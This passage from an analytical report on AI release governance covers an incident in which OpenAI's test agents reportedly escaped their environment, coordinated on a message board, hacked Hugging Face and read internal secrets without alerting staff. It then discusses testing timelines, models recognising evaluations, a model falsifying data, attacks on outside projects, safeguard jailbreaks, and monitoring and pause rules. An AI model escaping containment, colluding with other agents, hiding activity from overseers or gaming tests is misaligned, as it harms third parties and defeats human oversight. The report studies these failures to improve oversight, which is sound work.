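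The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent. The signs overlapped, since agents were using the same service in May, June and July, so together they would have added less than calculated. But the July evidence was probably much stronger than in the example. Knowledge of General Motors' faulty ignition switch was scattered in a similar way.

OpenAI says the agents' behavior did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it could require several kinds of specialist. When an unauthorized account is found, a security engineer wants to know which flaw made it possible, while a researcher who studies model behavior would be more interested in why an agent created it. In July, OpenAI identified the flaw and restarted the tests without establishing why the agents had acted as they did. This matches the component focus and the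 weak translation between specialists that Heath and Staudenmayer described.

### Nine days before OpenAI made the connection

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's internal systems on July 11. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. None of them alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

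OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic because, for its investigation, OpenAI made its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, while a monitor usually has to catch behavior that nobody has described in advance.

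Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. If the people who asked had known that OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet since May, they might have checked OpenAI's own tests. The break-in was over by then, but a check could still have helped Hugging Face's investigators and might have spared OpenAI some further damage.

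On July 19, an alert at 12:03 UTC warned of unusual activity, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same events. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible.

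*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) attributes much of the delay to inadequate monitoring. That is a fair explanation for July 11 to 13, when nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen what the agents were doing, but not for May 26 or June 27, when staff saw part of the agents' activity.

### Two employees who wrote to executives

The warnings in May and June came from staff and software that detected particular events. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times) reported that two other employees had already emailed top executives months before the break-in. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

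Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the full article, carried by DT Next. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

This warning reached people with the power to act, and they answered it, so on this account they overruled it and better routing would not have helped. The executives' reason also connects the tests to product launches. The research model had no release date, but OpenAI was running the same tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release. Similarly, NASA's promised date for Node 2 put pressure on decisions about other flights.

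No published evidence shows that release dates influenced the advice on June 27 or the restart on July 7. The on-call staff may never have heard of the executives' reply. But if the reply reflected how OpenAI's leaders generally felt about delays, staff could have learned, without being told, that interrupting a test was unwelcome.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. The New York Times article does not quote him disputing the email exchange. Its reporters saw messages from the employees, so its account is stronger evidence than memory alone, but the employees are anonymous and readers cannot see the full correspondence. The article discloses that the Times is suing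 OpenAI over copyright.

The employees pointed out a general weakness rather than predicting a break-in, and large companies receive many complaints of that kind. But this was the weakness that mattered in July, when OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover the tests involved. By August 26, about five weeks after discovering the break-in, OpenAI required such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The company could evidently extend monitoring that far once it made this a priority, though the work might have taken longer in the spring, with less urgency and fewer people.

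The article also describes a delayed response to a warning from outside the company. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official program for such reports. According to Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, it reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

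### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI wrote the main account of its own mistakes after attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence and Alabama's had sent it a subpoena, so it had reasons to choose its words carefully. But its admissions about the May observation and the June advice are more credible than flattering claims would be, because they make the company look worse.

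OpenAI accepted more blame in its August 26 post than in the technical report published with it. The report describes early signals that "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have". The post adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the signals when it published the report. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

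Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. This is the most serious gap in explaining why the warnings failed. The Rogers Commission could ask Reinartz why he had not called Aldrich, but OpenAI's report does not quote anyone from the May team or give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue.

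The outside study is good evidence of what the agents did, but it was not meant to establish what OpenAI's staff knew. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help them read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the study period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they reviewed date from July 7 or later. The study did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned fixes. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

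The terms also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the text, although the researchers stated that, except where they noted it, no removal had affected anything important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. Its researchers acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings.

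### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from their test environment (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that the company kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). In the complaint, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

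No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit was reported. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also reports allegations beyond the July incident. The state claims that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks. The complaint also alleges that an agent escaped during training on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but training continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting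 such incidents since the spring, but still took hours to stop a run.

The published record suggests that the executives who answered the two employees knew about the message board and let the tests continue, overruling a warning. It also suggests that the leaders handling the July repair never heard of the board, in which case the fault lies in how OpenAI passed information along. The record does not show who, if anyone, received the on-call staff's advice on June 27. If the case goes to trial, the state could seek the internal messages from that day and question the people who wrote them.

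## How much time testers get before an AI release, and proposals for more

OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks between the first sign of trouble in May 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in. Outside testers often get only a few days to examine a new model before its release. If they need two weeks to find a serious problem but have only three days, their finding will be late however well the company handles it. Several proposals would give testers more time or delay the launch until their results are in.

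### What companies and testers have disclosed

Companies often name their outside testers without saying how long the testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the cases in which a company or a tester gave a figure. Its author had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it. Most entries below come from that list. The entry for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times.

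| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
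| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Reportedly none |

The testers studied different risks and counted their time in different ways, so the table is poor evidence that testing periods are getting shorter. Companies that publish a figure may also differ from those that don't.

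Testers who get access to one model may not get access to the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute, a government body, could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. It had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organizations. Anthropic had since paused some outside cyber tests because of a security incident, but the article does not settle why the institute was kept from testing Mythos 5.1. By November the institute was testing again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists it with METR and Frontier Design among those who examined the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before release, but does not report how long they had.

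### Why a day of access is not a day of testing

The eight-day testing periods for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each included a weekend, which left six weekdays. The UK institute's American counterpart had one week for Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it attacking the model to find weaknesses. Testers also have to connect their software to the model, fix what breaks, and adapt tests designed for an earlier model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists designing, debugging and rerunning new tests among the benefits of a longer period.

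How quickly testers can run tests also matters. Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days, but could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. In one of Apollo's exercises, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester limited to 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once, compared with about 82% for 1,000 runs.

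Some tests can't be hurried because the model needs time to do the task. OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without human guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. A team with three days could run several such attempts at once, but it would hardly have time to run one, learn from it and design a better one. As models become able to work for longer on a single task, a fixed number of days will cover fewer rounds of testing.

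Some of the time before a release has to go to reading the test results. METR reports that it received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the launch. It sent preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to respond.

### Testing a version that nobody will use

Some testers in the table worked with checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier version, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 also concerned a version that Anthropic never released.

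Testing an early version can still show what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test a model both before and after adding safeguards because the two results mean different things. They compared four models on chemistry questions related to weapons, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. On a test of knowledge alone, the two models would have looked equally dangerous. The researchers had to use the public versions, so the study demonstrates the method but is not a full safety test.

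Safeguards are usually among the last things a company finishes, so testers have the least time to check them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute found a problem early enough for OpenAI to change GPT-5.5's safeguards in response. OpenAI's own outside contractors confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified (a jailbreak is a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The fix may well have been good, but the institute did not have enough time left to properly test whether the final version worked.

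### Why Apollo did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

Apollo usually tests a model by putting it in an invented situation that tempts it to deceive someone. This works only if the model behaves as it would in real use. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model so often recognized it was being tested that Apollo's results meant little. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention this in its reasoning.

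Useful evidence would have required new experiments. Apollo expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 at this stage". Anthropic disclosed the decision and released the model without an assessment from Apollo.

Apollo could have published a low rate of deception with a caveat, but many readers would have remembered only the rate. By declining to, it made clear that a result was missing. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating the missing result as a minor detail rather than a serious warning. A missing result is not evidence of danger, so the criticism is too strong if it means that the model was dangerous. But it is fair to expect a company to know before testing begins what it will do if the tests are inconclusive, because launching by default treats an inconclusive result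 as if the tests had found no problem.

Another week with the same tests would not have helped much, because the model would still have recognized them. Apollo needed time to build better tests, and could have done much of that work before the model existed if it had known what to expect. Seven months later, Apollo did publish figures for GPT-6 Astra, but said that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way. It cited the limited time and how often Astra wrote that it was being tested (41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one).

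The problem may be growing. In a review of what models represent internally during Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

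### Whether short tests miss more problems

Charnock and colleagues argue that giving testers more time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but they infer this from how testing works and do not measure the effect.

The table can't supply the missing evidence. Comparing the length of each model's tests with the number of serious problems users found after release could mislead, because companies may give testers longer with models that worry them. Long tests would then look useless or even harmful. Hard cases caused the same problem in the studies of drug-review deadlines.

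A better study would let testers continue for the full 20 business days even if the company released the model sooner, and record the date of each finding. If nearly all serious findings came in the first week, a longer minimum testing period would reveal little more. But if half came in the third and fourth weeks, companies that allowed only the short periods in the table would miss half of the serious findings.

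The UK institute's tests of Astra are one example of unfinished work. The institute gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, for instance by inventing fake identities to get malicious code accepted. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute could not tell whether Astra would have acted the same way had it believed they were real. It was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI published its report. The institute also reported that it had not completed some of its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring. It is not yet known whether those results would have changed the launch.

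### A minimum of 20 business days

Two documents from 2025 suggest giving testers at least 20 business days. The European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that makers of general-purpose AI can sign, calls this "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says this much time is often necessary for substantially new systems. The words "most" and "often" allow shorter tests in some cases.

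By this measure, the six weekdays for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were less than a third of what testers need, and the three days for Claude Opus 4.6 were 15%. Even METR's access to GPT-5, which began exactly 20 weekdays before the launch, met the standard only if it lasted until the launch. It is unclear from the public record whether it did.

Findings can still arrive too late when a minimum testing period is counted back from the launch. In the earlier hypothetical release, testers got a checkpoint on day 1 and the company signed contracts on day 25. Twenty business days take four weeks, so testing would end around day 28, well before formal approval but after the company had signed the contracts. For the findings to affect the decision, testing has to end before the commitment point, with time left to read the report.

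A rule setting a minimum testing period also has to deal with changes to the model. The company may never finish if every new checkpoint restarts the period, but without any restarts it can give testers one model and release a considerably better one. A sensible rule would restart the period only for changes above a stated size, but the company would have to run tests to measure the change.

A single fixed testing period suits some releases badly. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lightest, in which testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, might suit a minor update. The deepest, in which testers can inspect and retrain the model, might suit a large jump in ability or a launch that depends on the result. Better access can also partly make up for a shorter testing period. For example, a tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's answer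 may need fewer runs to get a reliable score. But longer and deeper tests take more time from both the company's staff and the testers, and can interfere with the company's release schedule.

### Testing early with a safety margin

If the final version comes too late to test, a company can test an earlier one and allow for how much the model may improve before release. Suppose the company's rules require strong safeguards for any model that scores 60 on a test of hacking ability. Past models gained an average of 4 points between the early test and release, and only one in twenty gained more than 9. The company could therefore treat any model with an early score of 51 or more as if it had already reached 60. A model that scored 50 would be unlikely to reach 60, so its launch would not have to wait for another test.

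The margin causes false alarms. A model that scores 51 early will most likely finish at about 55, below the threshold. The company can then either start building safeguards it may not need, or test the final version and wait for the result. The limited time at the end therefore goes mainly to models close to the threshold.

The size of the margin can decide the result. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which involves predicting how changes to a virus's shell affect its assembly, Astra scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. If an early checkpoint had scored 0.528, it would have counted as below the warning level with a margin of 0.05, but above it with a margin of 0.10. One reason to choose the larger margin is that OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or instructions might bring out more.

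No reasonable margin is large enough to cover a new model released under an old name. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that the earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had run additional tests and found the update safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on that model. A jump of 53 points is a good reason to test again, even though a reasoning test doesn't measure danger and some of the gain may have come from letting the model think for longer.

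A margin also makes sense only for abilities, because they tend to grow roughly predictably during training. A flaw in a model's behavior can appear or disappear between two checkpoints, and safeguards may not exist until the end. Testers would make the most of limited time by measuring abilities early, with a margin, and keeping the last days for safeguards and behavior.

### Deciding in advance what would stop a launch

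Researchers who run a clinical trial decide before it starts what result would end it early, partly because repeated checks raise the risk of a false result. A treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of looking effective if the researchers check once at the usual standard, but about a 14% chance if they check five times and stop at the first good result. The statistician Stuart Pocock worked out a stricter standard that brings the overall risk back to 5%. With five planned checks, the researchers stop only if a difference that large would arise by luck less than about 1.6% of the time.

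A test of an AI model can use a simpler boundary. Suppose testers plan 500 runs of a hacking exercise whose rules forbid attacks on outsiders, and the company agrees beforehand to hold the launch if there are six such attacks. The company would then hold the launch about 4% of the time if the model's true rate of attacks is 0.5%, which the company has decided it can tolerate, and about 93% of the time if the true rate is 2%. The testers can stop at the sixth attack because further runs cannot lower the count.

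This rule saves the most time when attacks are most frequent. At the rate the UK institute found for Astra, 60 attacks in 499 runs, the sixth attack would come after about 50 runs on average. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outsiders in only 2 of 500 runs, and the launch could have gone ahead under the rule.

Deciding beforehand also prevents a company that agreed to a limit of six attacks from quietly raising it to ten after seeing seven. The agreement should cover likely excuses as well, or a company could dismiss all 60 attacks by saying the model might have known it was in a simulation.

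Current rules are often less definite. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but asked what higher score would have met it. If nobody can say, the threshold does more to describe the company's judgment than to limit it.

Definite rules have failed too. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the company kept adjusting the model until it passed.

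A strict rule can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them would have forced a slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. In February 2026, the company dropped its core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A trial's rules are harder to abandon because outsiders approve them in advance and a separate committee usually watches the results.

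### Releasing in stages with a tested way back

A company can also release the model to a limited group first and expand access only if the results are good. In the earlier launch example, a flaw caused harm of 10 a week. If harm is proportional to the number of users, two weeks with a tenth of the users would cause harm of 2 instead of 20 before anyone withdrew the model.

Anthropic did this with the first Claude Mythos, releasing it only to organizations that could use it to repair important software. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. OpenAI applied the idea internally, restricting Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a programming assistant. OpenAI says that experience helped shape the safeguards it added for customers.

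A trial reveals little unless its first users resemble later ones. Security firms are unlikely to show what criminals would do with a model, and volunteers may be unusually careful. A small trial can also mislead when users like the flaw, as they did with the overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

To be able to return to an older model in practice, a company has to keep it running, reserve computing capacity for it, and check that customers' products still work without the new one. The company can rehearse this by switching a small share of its users back before the full launch. It can also put a right to withdraw the new model into its contracts, which would make it easier to act on a later finding. Anthropic uses part of such a system daily. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security.

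In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a release at short notice. It had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Amazon researchers found they could get around Fable's cyber safeguards by asking it to fix some code, and alerted the White House. On June 12 the US government asked Anthropic to take Fable down. Anthropic replied that the concern was misplaced, and the same day the government imposed export controls, which ITPro describes as essentially a ban on foreign users. Anthropic then changed the safeguards so that Fable refused Amazon's request more than 99% of the time. It restored access worldwide on July 1, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Fable #6*.

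So a finding that arrived after the launch still changed what users got within three weeks. Whether that change was warranted is disputed. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards had been sound, and the stricter version sent some ordinary programming work to an older model. The episode shows more clearly that a company can reverse a release than that this release needed reversing. It also shows how disruptive an unplanned reversal can be, since Anthropic had to negotiate with a government while its customers waited.

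### A court ruling about reviewing too late

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a plan's environmental effects before they irreversibly commit to it. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court applied this requirement to whaling. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, wanted to resume hunting gray whales. In 1996, federal officials signed an agreement to support the tribe's request for a quota from the International Whaling Commission. They finished their environmental assessment in October 1997 and concluded that the hunt would do no significant harm.

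The court ruled two to one that the assessment had come too late. The officials had promised their support before they began it, which gave them a reason to reach a conclusion that fitted the promise. The court ordered them to start again. A new assessment in 2001 also cleared the hunt, so better timing did not initially change the answer.

The people who challenged the hunt did not have to prove that an earlier assessment would have led to a different conclusion. Outsiders can rarely prove that about an AI company's tests, but they can more easily check whether the company signed its contracts before the tests ended.

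An AI version of the rule could forbid fixed launch dates in contracts and announcements until outside testers have reported. A company could still plan for a date if its contracts let it delay without a penalty. California's SB 53 does less. It requires large developers to publish a report on their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators before a public release, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Under SB 53, a company could still sign every contract in the first week and publish the report on launch day. Environmental review has a reputation for taking years, so AI companies would reasonably want a time limit on any equivalent.

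### The case against waiting longer

Four weeks is a long time for AI developers, who now release models often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a test lasting 20 working days would take up about 40% of the interval. But engineers can work on safeguards and product features while the tests run, so testing would delay the launch only by the time it continued after that work was finished.

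Waiting also harms people who would have benefited from the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that its measures of software flaws discovered roughly doubled with Mythos 5.2 compared with Mythos 5.1. During a longer hold, anyone who found those flaws by other means could still exploit them. Giving defenders early access answers much of this objection, but it doesn't help ordinary customers or the company's revenue. How long a wait is justified depends largely on how easily the company could withdraw the model, as the earlier holding-time calculation showed.

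A company that waits alone may also lose customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave this as a reason for weakening its safety policy, and told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. A minimum period that bound every large developer would remove most of the disadvantage, except against developers in countries that refused to adopt it. The penalties would also have to be large enough to deter violations. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which a company might willingly pay to launch a month sooner. But competition does not make waiting impossible, since OpenAI held back two models in 2026 without any such rule.

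*Beware delaying public deployment* objects that while a company holds back a model from the public, its own staff can use it to build the next one. Anthropic used the first version of Mythos internally from February 24, 2026, and had still not released it four months later. The post argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that does AI research inside a company, because its goals could shape those of every later model. A long delay leaves that danger in place, while outsiders fall further behind in understanding what the technology can do and a few people gain an advantage over everyone else. The post also argues that a limited release to selected partners provides few of the benefits of a public one. It therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

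The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run and is "far from confident" about the overall effect. The disagreement is about which danger is larger. People who mainly worry about criminals using the next model for cyberattacks should want a longer test before release, but those who mainly worry about an AI company losing control of its own models gain little from that test and may lose something.

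The objection is much weaker against a test that comes before internal use. If outside testers received a model before the company's researchers could rely on it, the same 20 business days would delay both groups and leave the gap between them about the same. OpenAI already requires Astra models to pass an alignment test before wider internal use. Extending this requirement to outside testing would set the company back more than a delay before launch, because it would also slow its own research.

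## Designs for getting a finding to someone who can stop a release

Extra weeks of testing do not help if the finding goes to someone who cannot delay the launch. Drilling companies, NASA, hospitals and nuclear regulators have tried to fix this kind of problem, and AI companies adopted several rules in 2026. A few of these designs have a track record, but most of the AI rules are too new to have one.

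### Giving more people the power to stop

Companies in dangerous industries often give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt unsafe-looking work without asking a manager. Whoever sees the danger can then act on it without having to escalate. But the right is not enough on its own. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, when the well blew out and killed 11 of them. Federal investigators concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the disaster.

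An AI company might worry that if anyone can stop a launch, nothing will launch. How serious this problem is depends on whether an objection cancels the launch or holds it for a check. In the earlier launch example, one model in ten is flawed, launching a sound model gains 20, and launching a flawed one loses 100. Suppose three reviewers each independently object to 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that the check reduces the payoff by 2 and establishes whether the model is flawed.

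| Rule | Average result if objections cancel the launch | Average result if objections hold it for a check |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Two of the three must object | 14.0 | 14.3 |

The company does better to require two objections to cancel a launch, because a single reviewer would block too many sound models, but one objection should be enough to pause it. This suggests letting many people pause a launch but only a few cancel it. The advantage of this arrangement would be smaller in practice, because reviewers who read the same report tend to make the same mistakes, and few checks settle a question completely.

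NASA tried giving a separate group of engineers more power. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before the Challenger accident, the manager of the booster project had waived his own launch constraint six times.

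In June 2006, under the reformed system, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the second shuttle flight after Columbia. They were concerned that foam might still break off one part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to fly. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched in July and landed safely.

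The full objection reached the person with the authority to stop the flight in time, which had not happened with Challenger. Griffin then overruled it. The safe landing is only weak evidence that he was right, but he made the choice knowingly and gave his reasons. One flight can't establish that the new system works, but it does show that a leader can still reject findings that arrive by a better route.

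### Who advises and who decides at AI companies

The safety policies of the three companies below differ in who has the last word.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft and criticize a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust are told afterward, and must approve in one special case |
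| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | A company governance body | Not specified |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, a say in the final decision. An officer who must approve a release is better placed to stop it than a committee that can only make recommendations. But the policy's approval procedure does not cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, so an outsider can't tell whether the officer has a veto.

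When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as applying when the decision rests "partly" on that argument, but the current policy requires approval only when the argument plays "a major role". If the chief executive judges whether it does, he can influence whether the board gets a vote.

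The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This addresses the commitment point, because someone responsible for safety sees a contract that could make a launch hard to delay. The benefit depends on what the officer looks for, since a contract that sets the launch a week before the tests end may not breach any rule.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. When it uses outside reviewers, it sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally approved the report, so a reviewer who finds a serious mistake will probably be too late to change that decision. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board's review and may eventually require this. Since April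 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, 2025) requires a governance body to approve the safety case before general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels, so that body can stop the release. An earlier version named several internal councils that might give this approval, but a tester reading the policy would not know which one to approach.

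OpenAI's arrangements were changing in late 2026. OpenAI says only that decisions from its new safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A company that reorganizes such a team needs to tell testers who will now receive their findings. OpenAI also plans to revise the framework that sets out these roles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

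Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Most of the policies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

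Governance was also where companies could most easily improve. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This would require no new science, because at least one competitor has already written down each practice.

These scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can hold companies to than of how companies behave, because they rate written policies. A company might handle warnings well despite a vague policy, or ignore a precise one. The ratings also predate Anthropic's current rules, and one of the researchers helped write the standard that the study used for scoring.

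### Pausing when nobody is sure

A tester with the right to stop something still has to decide how to respond to an ambiguous warning. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's default was to continue. The company has since made stopping the default for some of its work.

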